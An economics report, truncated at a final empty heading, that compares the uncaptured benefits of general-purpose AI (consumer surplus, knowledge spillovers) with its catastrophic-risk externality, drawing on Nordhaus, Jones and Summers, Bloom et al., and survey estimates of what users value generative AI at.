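# Do the Positive Spillovers of AI Offset Its Catastrophic-Risk Externality?

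## The two external effects and what it would mean to offset them

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train and sell general-purpose AI systems. Much of the effect of their work falls on outsiders. Customers often get far more from a system than they pay for it, rivals copy the methods behind it, and scientists and other firms build on the system. The same systems could also help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control, and in either case most of the people killed would not be shareholders in the company.

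Economists analyze both effects as externalities. An AI company has reason to do too little good if it keeps only a little of the benefit, and to take too much risk if it would bear only a little of the harm. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether the benefits to others offset the risks to others, partly because "offset" can mean at least three things.

### Effects that no price carries

An externality is an effect of someone's decision on others for which the decider neither pays nor is paid. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), notes that externalities are sometimes tiny and that they are among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. Pollution is the textbook example of a harmful one. In the IMF's *Externalities*, the polluter weighs its own costs against its own profits and leaves out its neighbours'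 medical bills and the lost tourist trade, so it produces more than it would if it had to count those losses.

The standard remedy is a corrective tax equal to the external harm, called a Pigouvian tax after the British economist A. C. Pigou. *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?* (2025), from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a think tank, gives the example of a railroad whose trains damage a farmer's crops. The government charges the railroad the value of those crops. The railroad then has to pay for corn just as it pays for wages and fuel, so it runs a train only when the train is worth more than everything it uses up. The tax is meant to get the number of trains right, and because that number is rarely zero, some corn may still burn.

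A decision can also benefit people other than the person making it. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Production, Consumption, and Externalities* gives the example of a flu shot, which under some conditions cuts the expected number of other people who catch the flu by as much as 1.5. The private return on the shot is the patient's smaller chance of a week in bed. The social return also includes the weeks in bed that other people avoid. Patients who consider only the private return will sometimes skip a shot that is well worth having for the town as a whole. A corrective subsidy equal to the external benefit would lead them to get it.

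Research works the same way. A firm that pays for research adds to a stock of knowledge that other firms draw on. According to the IMF explainer, the private return therefore falls short of the social return, and firms do too little research. The captured share is the fraction of an innovation's total social value that the innovator keeps as profit. Suppose a baker works out how to keep bread fresh for two more days and every bakery in town copies the method. If the town gains $100,000 a year from it and the baker keeps $4,000 of that as profit, the captured share is 4 percent. The economist William Nordhaus put the average for American business lower, near 2.2 percent.

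An effect on a third party is not by itself a market failure, a point that *A Tale of Two Externalities* credits to economists since Jacob Viner. A technical externality, such as smoke, changes what other people can produce or consume, and prices don't reflect the effect. A pecuniary externality affects others only through prices. When a second bakery opens and the first has to charge less, the first baker loses money, but his customers gain exactly what he loses on the bread he still sells. Liebowitz and Margolis, writing about network externalities (the gain to existing users when a new one joins), held that pecuniary externalities are not market failures.

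Lists of AI's harms often mix pecuniary and technical externalities. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes environmental pressure on local communities, the displacement of workers and artists, and "systemic risks from rapid frontier development" among the harms that AI can impose on others. Much of a displaced translator's loss is a saving for her clients. Her loss may be a reason to compensate her, but it is not by itself evidence that there is too much machine translation. An engineered pandemic that kills a million people produces no matching saving, so catastrophic risk is an almost purely technical externality.

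### Why a product sold at cost can still be under-invented

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. Someone who would pay $30 for an umbrella, and buys one for the $10 it costs to make and deliver, gets $20 of surplus. That $20 is not an external benefit at the moment of sale, because the buyer receives it and takes it into account when deciding whether to buy. Everyone who values an umbrella above its cost already buys one, so a subsidy would only add buyers who value umbrellas at less than they cost.

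The case is different when the product does not exist yet. Suppose a drug would cost $1 billion to develop and a dollar a pill to make, and a million patients would each gain $3,000 from a single pill. Once the drug exists, a dollar is the right price, because a higher price turns away poorer patients whom the firm could treat for almost nothing. But at a dollar a pill the firm never recovers its $1 billion, and a firm that foresees this will not develop the drug, even though it would be worth about $3 billion to patients. The patients' surplus needs no correction when the drug is sold, but it is an unpaid benefit when the firm decides whether to develop the drug, because the patients do not make that decision. A patent is a compromise that lets the inventor charge more than cost for some years, during which some patients go without.

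Knowledge that leaks is different. A rival who learns from a published method, or by taking the product apart, and uses that knowledge has made no bargain with the inventor, so the benefit is external however the inventor prices the product. This is a spillover in the strict sense. In the looser, more common sense, a spillover is any value from an innovation that reaches people other than the innovator, whether through lower prices, imitation or later inventions. The distinction matters in practice for AI. If a subscriber gets $200 worth of help a month for $20, that is evidence that developers may have too little reward for building the system, but not that anyone should subsidise subscriptions.

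### The developer's payoff and society's

Let B be the social benefit of an AI system if nothing goes badly wrong, meaning its value to everyone, including the developer, minus the cost of running it. The developer captures a share s of this benefit, so it keeps sB. Profit that the developer merely takes from a rival, which economists call business stealing, benefits the developer but adds nothing to B. Let C be the cost of development, p the probability that the system causes a catastrophe, and L the loss to everyone if it does, including whatever part of B the catastrophe wipes out. D is the part of L that the developer itself bears.

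| | Benefit | Development cost | Expected loss | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | sB | C | pD | sB − C − pD |
| Society | B | C | pL | B − C − pL |
| Society minus developer | (1 − s)B | 0 | p(L − D) | (1 − s)B − p(L − D) |

This report is about the two quantities in the bottom row, which the developer leaves out of its calculations. They are the uncaptured benefit, (1 − s)B, and the catastrophic-risk externality, p(L − D), which is the expected loss from an AI catastrophe that falls on people other than the developer.

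Liability can raise D only up to what the developer is worth. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, in which a malicious user of an Anthropic model carries out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage and Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Even if a court held the company liable for all the damage, it could collect no more than $800 billion, so others would bear at least $4.2 trillion of L. A catastrophe that killed the developer's own staff along with everyone else would also increase D, but it would increase L far more.

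To illustrate with invented numbers, let B be $1,000 billion, s 5 percent, C $30 billion, p one in a thousand, L $200 trillion, and D $1 trillion, which is roughly the whole value of a very large company. The developer expects to gain 50 − 30 − 1, or $19 billion, so it goes ahead. The expected net benefit to society is 1,000 − 30 − 200, or $770 billion. The developer doesn't capture $950 billion of the benefit and doesn't bear $199 billion of the expected loss.

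### Three questions behind one word

The claim that AI's benefits offset its risks may mean that the world is better off with AI than without it (B − C − pL > 0). For the railroad, the equivalent question is whether the county is better off with both the line and the scorched corn than with neither. In the invented case, the world is better off with AI by $770 billion.

Whether developers build too much AI or too little, and too fast or too slowly, depends on the benefit and harm of the next step, not on the totals. A railroad that has made a county rich still runs one train too many if the last train of the day earns $100 and burns $300 of corn. Similarly, each larger AI model adds to both B and pL. If those additions had the same proportions as the totals, the developer in the example would be building too little, since it ignores $950 billion of benefit and only $199 billion of harm. But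 most of the benefit might come from routine systems and most of the danger from the few most capable ones. Developers would then build too much at the most capable end, even if AI's total benefits exceeded its total harms.

People also use "offset" to mean that the benefits are so large that the risk may go uncorrected. This meaning concerns the developer's other choice, care, which is how much to spend on making the system safe. Suppose a screen for the locomotive's chimney costs $50 a year and saves $1,000 of corn. The railroad won't fit it, because the corn belongs to someone else. The trade the trains bring doesn't justify leaving the screen off, because they would bring the same trade with it on. Likewise, suppose a precaution costs the AI developer $5 billion and halves p. It would save society $100 billion of expected loss but save the developer only half a billion, so the developer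 leaves it out. In this example, AI is well worth having, but its developer has reason both to build too little of it and to skip a precaution worth twenty times its cost.

### Barnes, Barnett and a tax on development

*Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, argues that AI companies stand to earn enormous profits while society at large bears the costs. It compares those costs to the pollution from chemical companies and the systemic risk from large banks. Competition makes the problem worse, the guide argues, because even a well-meaning company in a race has less and less to spare for safety. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* likewise says that companies are racing "without appropriate caution or restraint" and that governments are too poorly equipped to stop them.

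Barnes expanded on the argument in *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Several heads of AI companies have said in public that the technology could be catastrophic, but they build it anyway. The only rational explanation Barnes could see was that they feared somebody else would build it first. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off, and he thought the usual way out was for government to impose minimum standards.

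His evidence on care is weaker than his reasoning. He estimated that 2023 spending on more capable AI was 250 times spending on safer AI, comparing about $25 billion of investment in generative AI with about $100 million of philanthropy. That leaves out safety work inside the companies. For the companies' own spending, he guessed a ratio of about 100 to 1, but he also guessed that 10 to 20 percent of the staff at a developer such as Google DeepMind work on safety, and the two guesses are hard to reconcile. No ratio could show whether a developer spends too little, because that depends on how far another dollar would lower p and how much of L the developer ignores.

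Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, replied under Barnes's announcement of the guide, noting that he had not read the full report. He wrote that AI has negative externalities "like any technology" and is unusual only in that its good and bad effects will both be large. He added that irreversibility is not unique to AI either, since nobody can roll back electricity. He doubted that developers had a reason to race, since an existential risk would fall on them as well. He thought the main danger was that nobody can easily foresee what wide deployment of AI will do over decades, so developers may make mistakes out of ignorance even without bad incentives. In his view, a tax on AI development, or regulation to similar effect, would make sense if the negative externalities were large and the positive ones did not outweigh them. Barnett (2026) has since gone further in *Why I reject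 the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defending speeding AI up largely for the medical and economic gains to people now alive.

Barnett is right that Barnes's passage omits the benefits to users and imitators, which on the invented numbers are nineteen times the companies' profits. The passage compares only those profits with society's costs. Barnett's condition is also the right one for the policy he names, because a tax on development affects its scale, and one externality is a reason for more development while the other is a reason for less.

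But Barnes complained mostly about a lack of care, with companies cutting corners and underinvesting in safety. A tax on the amount of development would not make companies take more precautions, and large spillovers are no reason to skip them. Like AI companies, banks and chemical plants can do more damage than they can pay for, but the size of the damage differs. A chemical company can often pay for a river cleanup, while the cyberattack Ball describes would cost six times what Anthropic could pay.

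The knowledge problem is harder to separate from the externality than Barnett allowed, because a developer decides how hard to look for danger and looks harder the more it stands to lose. In the invented case, suppose a set of tests could reveal whether p is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. The higher value would add $1.8 trillion to society's expected loss but only $9 billion to the developer's, so the developer has much less reason to run the tests than everyone else has to want them run.

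Ignorance also makes it hard to set the right tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that Pigouvian taxes miss the best outcome when developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. To see roughly why in the notation above, let q be the developer's private estimate of p. The developer already counts a loss of qD, so a tax that made it face society's full expected loss would have to equal pL − qD, and the regulator does not know q. Their alternative has two stages. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox, a test with limited exposure, and then uses the results of any trial to allow public release or withdraw the system. In their model this reaches the social optimum. In practice, a trial delays release, and it helps only if the system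 cannot do its worst damage during the trial.

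## How much of an innovation's value its maker captures

The uncaptured benefit, (1 − s)B, depends on the captured share, s. Nobody can yet observe s over the whole life of an AI system, but economists have debated its size for innovation in general since the late 1950s and have several estimates.

### Why markets pay for too little knowledge

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1959 that a firm pays for research when it expects the revenue to exceed the cost. It would therefore do as much research as society wants if it could predict the results and sell them for everything they are worth to other people. A paint company looking for a faster-drying paint comes fairly close to meeting those conditions, but one studying the chemistry of surfaces in general does not, because its discoveries may turn out to matter most in medicine or oil drilling, and it sells only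 paint.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated invention as the production of knowledge and thought a market in knowledge would work badly. Research is risky, and firms cannot easily insure against its failure. Reusing knowledge costs almost nothing, and, as with the dollar pill, charging more than cost turns people away. The inventor will also have trouble collecting any price at all. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has seen it, and then he has no reason to pay. If he does pay, he can sell copies himself.

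Some of the value that an innovation's maker doesn't capture comes from inventions that other people make later. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), newer theories of growth treat invention as the combining of existing ideas, so each new idea opens up more combinations than the one before. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, an eleventh adds ten more, and a twelfth adds eleven. The person who had the eleventh idea cannot charge for the inventions that others make by combining it with other ideas.

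Firms don't necessarily do too little research. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, list forces that can lead to too much. A firm may spend heavily on a slight improvement to win a rival's customers, several teams may race to the same result, and people who find the easy ideas today leave harder ones for later researchers. Theory alone cannot settle whether these forces outweigh those that lead to too little research. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a book on government support for computing research, covers several serious theoretical objections to public funding but concludes that the evidence still favors the usual presumption of too little research.

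### Nordhaus's 2.2 percent

The best-known estimate of the share innovators capture comes from Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what an innovator earns beyond the normal return on its investment and risk.

His model starts with a competitive industry in which everyone produces at cost C0 and charges C0. An innovation lowers the innovator's cost to C1, and the innovator sets a new price:

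P1 = C1 + α(C0 − C1)

Here α is the fraction of the saving that the innovator keeps at first. Suppose an innovation cuts the cost of making a part from $10 to $9. If α is 7 percent, the new price is $9.07, so the innovator keeps 7 cents of the dollar saved and buyers get 93 cents.

The innovator's 7 cents shrink over time as patents expire, rivals copy the method or find a way around it, and something better comes along. Nordhaus assumed the innovator's share shrinks at a rate of λ per year, so that after θ years it is αe^(−λθ). If λ is 20 percent, the share halves about every three and a half years. It falls to 2.6 cents after five years and less than a cent after ten, and buyers receive the rest.

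Nordhaus estimated α by comparing profit margins with productivity growth, since innovators who keep more of their savings will have higher margins when productivity is growing fast. In his model, steady productivity growth at rate h adds αh/(λ − h) to the margin. He used data on American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001 and ran the comparison eight ways, using single years or ten-year averages, two forms of the equation, and levels or changes. His estimates of α ranged from 5.9 to 10.4 percent, and he took 7 percent as his central figure.

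He assumed λ rather than estimating it. He chose 20 percent because it fits the rate at which patent holders stop renewing their patents, though published figures for the depreciation of research run from 10 to 25 percent. The choice greatly affects α, which averages 3.6 percent across his eight versions if λ is 10 percent and 17.4 percent if λ is 40 percent. What an innovator keeps over the life of an innovation changes much less, because a firm that loses its lead quickly must have kept more at the start to earn the same margins.

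Nordhaus then combined α and λ with economic growth of 3 percent a year and a discount rate of 10 percent. He did not set out the steps, but they are easy to reconstruct. If an innovation saves society $1 in its first year, and the saving is permanent and grows with the economy, its present value is 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or $14.29. The innovator's share of the saving starts at 7 percent and shrinks by 20 percent a year, so its present value is 0.07/(0.10 + 0.20 − 0.03), or 26 cents, which is 1.8 percent of the total.

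Nordhaus's own estimate was 2.2 percent. The gap may come from rounding, since the average α across his eight versions is 8.3 percent, which gives 2.2 percent. His estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. The same reconstruction gives 0.6 to 3.1 percent, which matches his high end more closely than his low end.

The captured share also depends on how heavily the future is discounted, because the innovator collects most of its profit within a few years while the public benefits indefinitely. With a discount rate of 5 percent instead of 10, the same calculation gives a share of about 0.6 percent.

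The exact figure is uncertain. Productivity and profits both rise in booms, regardless of who captures the gains from innovation, and Nordhaus blamed this for the failure of a more elaborate version of his model. Ten-year averages, which should smooth out much of the business cycle, gave higher values of α, between 9 and 10 percent. American productivity also benefits from foreign inventions, and American inventions raise productivity abroad, but Nordhaus could not tell which way this distorts the result. An economy-wide average also doesn't show the big differences between industries. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial share of their products' value while their patents last. Farming had very rapid productivity growth, but neither farmers nor farm equipment makers became especially profitable.

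Nordhaus applied the figure to the stock market boom of the late 1990s. He calculated that if internet and computer firms could keep 90 percent of the value they were creating, their shares should have risen by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise. If they could keep only 7 percent, the rise should have been about $410 billion. If anything, he expected them to keep a smaller share than firms in other industries, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Matching the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had once taken many scholars and a publishing house, but by 2004 there were free encyclopedias online. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the paper, suggests that the bubble may have formed partly because investors overestimated how much of the value the new firms could keep.

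Nordhaus's 2.2 percent leaves out the normal return. A company that spends $1 billion on research and earns back the $1 billion plus an ordinary profit has no Schumpeterian profit. The s in this report is broader because it covers everything the developer takes in before subtracting the cost of development. In the invented AI example, the developer captures 5 percent of a $1,000 billion benefit and spends $30 billion on development. It keeps $20 billion, or 2.1 percent of the $970 billion net social gain. A captured share of 5 percent before development costs is therefore roughly consistent with Nordhaus's figure, and using 2.2 percent for s would slightly overstate the uncaptured benefit.

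### Counting the gain to the whole economy

Nordhaus estimated the share of an innovation's value that the innovator captures, while Jones and Summers compared innovation's total value with its cost. Earlier researchers had mostly studied particular technologies. Zvi Griliches, for instance, found in 1958 that each dollar spent on developing hybrid corn had returned about $7. Such studies tend to cover successful technologies because few people write about the failures.

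Jones and Summers avoided this by taking the entire economy at once. Imagine that a country stops all innovation for a single year and then picks up exactly where it left off, with the same projects in the same order. It saves one year of innovation spending, which is a share x/y of its income. Afterwards it reaches every level of productivity a year late, so its income is lower by one year's growth, g, in every later year. At a discount rate of r, that permanent loss is worth g/r. The benefit per dollar of innovation is therefore:

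(g/r) / (x/y)

For the United States, they used growth in income per person of 1.8 percent, research and development (R&D) spending of 2.7 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and a discount rate of 5 percent. This gives (0.018/0.05)/0.027, or $13.30 of benefit for each dollar spent on R&D.

The method is appealing because it accounts for many effects without measuring each one separately. If one firm takes a customer from another, GDP rises only by whatever the new product adds. GDP also includes the extra output from rivals who copy an invention and from later inventions that build on it. Spending on failed projects and duplicated research is included in x.

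The weak point is the assumption that R&D produces all of the growth. Jones and Summers tried a series of changes to it, and to the way they measured the benefits:

| Change to the baseline | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Research takes 10 years to pay off | $8.10 |
| Research takes 20 years to pay off | $4.90 |
| Count private net investment as a cost of innovation | $5.30 |
| Count all growth in capital per person as a cost of innovation | $4.00 |
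| Add the value of longer lives (middling assumptions) | $18.10 |
| Correct for overstated inflation of 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |

The rows that count investment as a cost matter most, because many ideas are useless until someone builds them into a machine. A faster chip design, for example, needs a factory to make the chip. Jones and Summers's conservative estimate was about $5, and they wrote that it was hard to get below $4. They thought $10 or even $20 was easy to reach after allowing for health and mismeasured prices.

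Combining their own corrections can bring the estimate below $4. They allowed that some improvements might need no new investment, as when workers in a Swedish ironworks got steadily more productive without any. If half of all productivity growth were like that, and all growth in capital per person counted as a cost, the benefit would be about $2 per dollar, which is still a very good return but far below $13.

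Jones and Summers did not measure what innovators earn, so these ratios allow only a rough check on the captured share. If innovators as a group just earned back their spending with a normal return, they would keep about $1 of every $5 to $20 of benefit, or 5 to 20 percent. The share would be lower to the extent that governments and universities did the spending, since they mostly don't sell the results. The 5 to 20 percent range is higher than Nordhaus's 2.2 percent largely because it includes the normal return, which he left out.

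### Separating knowledge from stolen customers

Economy-wide figures cannot show how firms affect one another. When one company does more research, other firms may learn from it or lose customers to it, and a simple comparison mixes the two effects. If the loss of customers were the larger effect, firms might be doing too much research.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separate two effects of other companies' research on a company: the knowledge it gains and the sales it loses. They can do this because companies with similar technology often don't compete. A maker of hearing aids and a maker of phones may both patent methods of processing sound, so each can learn from the other's research without losing sales. Two phone makers with quite different technology compete for the same buyers but can learn less from each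 other.

They measured how close two firms are in technology by comparing how their patents are spread across patent classes, and how close they are in the market by comparing how their sales are spread across industries. For each firm, they then added up the research of all other firms twice, once giving more weight to technological neighbors and once to competitors. If knowledge leaks between firms, research by technological neighbors should raise a firm's productivity. If rivals steal business, their research should lower the firm's market value without lowering its productivity.

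When a field becomes promising, every firm in it will do more research and do well, even if none of them learns from the others, which makes spillovers hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues addressed this by using changes in federal and state R&D tax breaks, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others for reasons largely unrelated to how promising their field is. They concluded that the benefits of knowledge spillovers were much larger than the losses firms cause by taking business from rivals, and that the social return to R&D was at least twice the private return. They also found that smaller firms produced less social benefit per dollar, because they tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use what they learn.

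Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated an earlier study with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms, nearly three times as many as before. The estimated social return to R&D rose from 55 to 57.7 percent a year, while the private return fell from about 21 to 13.6 percent. The ratio of social to private return therefore rose from about three to about four, mostly because the private return fell. Spillovers hardly changed over thirty years, apart from a temporary rise around the dot-com boom.

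The new estimate of the social return, 57.7 percent, is the sum of what another dollar of R&D adds each year to the firm's own output and to other firms' output. The median firm in the sample has annual sales of 2.345 times its accumulated R&D. When a firm's own R&D rises by 1 percent, its sales rise by 0.015 percent, and when its technological neighbors' R&D rises by 1 percent, its sales rise by 0.231 percent. Another dollar of R&D therefore adds 2.345 × 0.015, or 3.5 cents a year, to the firm's own output and 2.345 × 0.231, or 54.2 cents a year, to other firms' output.

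The firm also takes some sales from its rivals. Lucking and colleagues calculated this gain from the fall in a firm's market value when its rivals do more research, assuming that half of the fall reflects lost sales and half reflects lower prices. The gain adds 10.1 cents to the 3.5, for a private return of 13.6 percent.

About three-quarters of the private return is thus business stealing, which creates no value. When it is excluded, the firm captures only 6 percent of the value it creates, rather than the 24 percent obtained by dividing the full private return by the social return. The 6 percent estimate is fragile, since the same calculation gives about 18 percent in the earlier sample, where a firm's own research had a larger effect on its own sales.

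In the new data, using tax changes cut the estimated effect of neighbors' research on a firm's market value by about two-thirds, which suggests that the simpler comparison had also picked up good news that reached the whole field at once. The estimated effect on productivity, which is used to calculate the social return, held up.

Jones and Summers point out that any study of this kind has to limit which spillovers it looks for. These two studies cover listed companies with patents and leave out university research and most of what later inventors will do with today's ideas, so the true social return could be higher.

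### The next dollar, and the disaster that did not happen

Most of these figures describe past innovation as a whole, not a developer's next step. Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is an average share of gains that innovations had already delivered. The $13.30 is an average over everything the country spent on innovation, including failed projects. To estimate the return on an additional dollar, Jones and Summers needed a theory of how research produces growth.

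Jones and Summers also estimated the return on the next dollar of research spending, using a model in which extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work and past discoveries can make new ones either easier or harder. The next dollar returned between $3.70 and $11.40, compared with an average of $13.30. They used this model because the simplest theories, in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of growth and the next dollar returns as much as the average one, don't fit history very well. The number of researchers has risen for decades while growth has not. At the bottom of the range, doubling research spending raises the output of new ideas by only 17 percent, but the ideas are worth so much to later researchers that the spending still returns more than it costs.

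The estimates of Bloom and colleagues are for an extra dollar spent by a typical listed company, and an AI developer's next dollar may be quite different. If it pays for a model that beats a competitor's by a few months, much of what the developer earns may be business stealing, and the public gains only from having the better model a little sooner. If it pays for a new method that the whole field then copies, the developer may capture far less than the average. A government cannot tell from a historical average which of these a subsidy would fund.

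None of the estimates includes a catastrophe either. All of them infer the benefits of innovation from growth, profits or sales in a period when no invention killed a large part of the population. They would reflect a harm that reduced measured output, such as an accident that destroyed a factory, but not the risk of a disaster that did not happen.

If American innovation had carried a one in a thousand chance of a $200 trillion disaster every year from 1948 to 2001, the expected loss would have been $200 billion a year. The chance of getting through all 54 years without a disaster would still have been about 95 percent. If none had occurred, Nordhaus would have had the same profit and productivity data, which would not have reflected the expected loss, and he would still have estimated that innovators captured 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations.

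## How much of AI's value its developers capture

Estimates of the share of value that past innovators captured range from about 2 to 20 percent, depending on what is counted. Estimating the share for AI requires knowing both how much developers take in and how much their systems are worth to everyone. Companies disclose some of what they take in. The systems' total value is harder to measure because most people use AI tools without paying, so economists have had to ask them how much they value the tools.

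### What users would want for giving it up

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults who use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for one hypothetical payment, picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The share of people who refused at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access.

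The smallest payment a person would accept to give up an AI tool is a direct measure of consumer surplus. A subscriber who gives up a $20 tool also stops paying the $20, so the amount she names is already net of the price, as Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the estimates.

The researchers recruited both samples through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. After cleaning the data, they had 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They multiplied the mean value by the number of American users aged 18 to 64 and by twelve months.

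| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The 2025 median is $3.39 in the paper's table but $2.27 in its running text. The table's figure is safer to use because it fits the survey results in a set of slides by Collis, one of the co-authors. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* gives the same $98 mean and reports that 50.6 percent of users refused $3 and 46.5 percent refused $7, which puts the median a little above $3. However, Collis dates that survey to the end of 2024, not July 2025. If he is right, the growth between the table's two columns took well over a year.

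The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users place a very high value on these tools. This makes the total sensitive to the $500 cap, the highest offer. The researchers fitted a logit curve, in which the share of people refusing a price p is 1/(1 + (p/m)^β), where m is the median and β sets how fast refusals fall as the price rises. The published mean and median for 2026 imply a β of about 0.41. On that curve, about 70 percent of the $124.50 mean comes from prices above $100. A cap of $100 would give a surplus of about $53 billion a year, and a cap of $1,000 would give about $280 billion. For any β below 1, the total grows without limit as the cap rises.

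Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative because 12 percent of respondents refused $500. But the curve implies that about 18 percent would refuse that amount, so it may be too high at the top, where most of the estimated value is.

They list other reasons for caution. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, and people who take online surveys may be keener on technology than other people. Other biases could make the estimate too low. Losing AI for a year may be worse than losing it for twelve separate months, and people may forget the AI built into search engines and customer service. When Collis and his colleagues made real offers for giving up Facebook, the valuations were 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. But people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so a developer could never have charged users the whole surplus.

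The researchers also leave out sellers' profits and every external effect, good or bad, including addiction, lost expertise and faster or slower scientific discovery. The $172.3 billion is therefore only part of the uncaptured benefit, (1 − s)B. It excludes the gains to rivals that copy a method and to scientists who build on one, as well as the risk of catastrophe.

Nguyen's update estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. Since March, all the growth has come from new users, while the value each user places on the tools has fallen slightly.

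### From revenue to a captured share

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $116.2 billion estimate of users' surplus with $14.2 billion, which they describe as worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025. If sellers and users split the value, the sellers' share is 14.2/(14.2 + 116.2), or 11 percent. With the March 2026 surplus, the share is 8 percent.

The $14.2 billion is a July 2025 forecast by Gartner (2025), a market research firm, of what customers of all kinds, including organizations, would spend on generative AI models that year. Gartner (2026) later put the 2025 figure at $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. The category also looks narrow. Gartner counted $5.7 billion of such spending worldwide in 2024, when Collis put revenue in the United States alone at about $7 billion. Collis compared American revenue with American surplus and put the developers'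 share at 7 percent.

The laboratories' own sales are much larger. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $68 billion a year, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together they come to about $118 billion a year.

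These figures are uncertain and mostly unaudited. The press gets OpenAI's from people who have seen its investor presentations. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual figure had come down from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. iXBT notes that Anthropic counts all of a sale made through a cloud company such as Amazon as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

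Dividing $118 billion of revenue by the sum of that revenue and the $183 billion surplus gives a captured share of 39 percent, about five times the lowest figure above. Most of the increase comes from comparing different groups, because the revenue is worldwide and largely from businesses, while the surplus belongs to American individuals. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue to businesses, and Blake attributed just over half of OpenAI's to them. Excluding business revenue leaves at most $38.6 billion, which still includes consumers outside the US, and lowers the share to at most 17 percent.

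| Revenue counted | Surplus counted | Captured share |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion, US, 2024 (Collis) | $97 billion, US users, 2024 | 7% |
| $14.2 billion, world, 2025 (Gartner) | $172.3 billion, US users, March 2026 | 8% |
| $14.2 billion, world, 2025 (Gartner) | $116.2 billion, US users, July 2025 | 11% |
| $28.3 billion, world, 2026 (Gartner) | $183 billion, US users, July 2026 | 13% |
| $38.6 billion, the two laboratories' consumer sales, late 2026 | $183 billion, US users | 17% |
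| $118 billion, all the two laboratories' sales, late 2026 | $183 billion, US users | 39% |

The last row would be much lower if it counted what businesses gain. The survey measured what AI is worth to individuals, not to their employers, although almost half of the 2026 sample used it at work. If a hypothetical insurer pays $1 million for AI and saves $3 million in clerical costs, the $183 billion excludes its $2 million surplus. Competition will pass some of that surplus on to policyholders, who don't know they have gained from AI. If all the laboratories' business customers gained as much per dollar spent as this insurer, their surplus would be about $158 billion, and the 39 percent would become 26.

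In his essay *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026), a technology executive and investor, argues that the productivity gains from AI go to the firm using it and, in time, to its customers. He and two co-authors studied 51 successful business uses of AI. The median productivity gain was 71 percent where AI agents handled the work alone, passing only hard cases to people, and 30 percent where people had to approve the work. Because the study covered only successes, it cannot show how much a typical business gains from AI.

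Revenue also overstates what a developer captures, because B is net of running costs. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. If all of the computing was used to answer customers, Anthropic kept about 45 cents of each dollar of sales. Applying the same fraction to both companies cuts the 39 percent to about 22. Some of the computing must have been used to train new models, which belongs to the development cost, C, so the right figure is between 22 and 39 percent.

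Profits are a poor guide to capture for the same reason. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic lost $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A company can lose money paying for next year's model while capturing a good part of the value of this year's. Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is an even worse guide. About $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, which arose because the company had become more valuable.

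### What pushes the share down, and what could raise it

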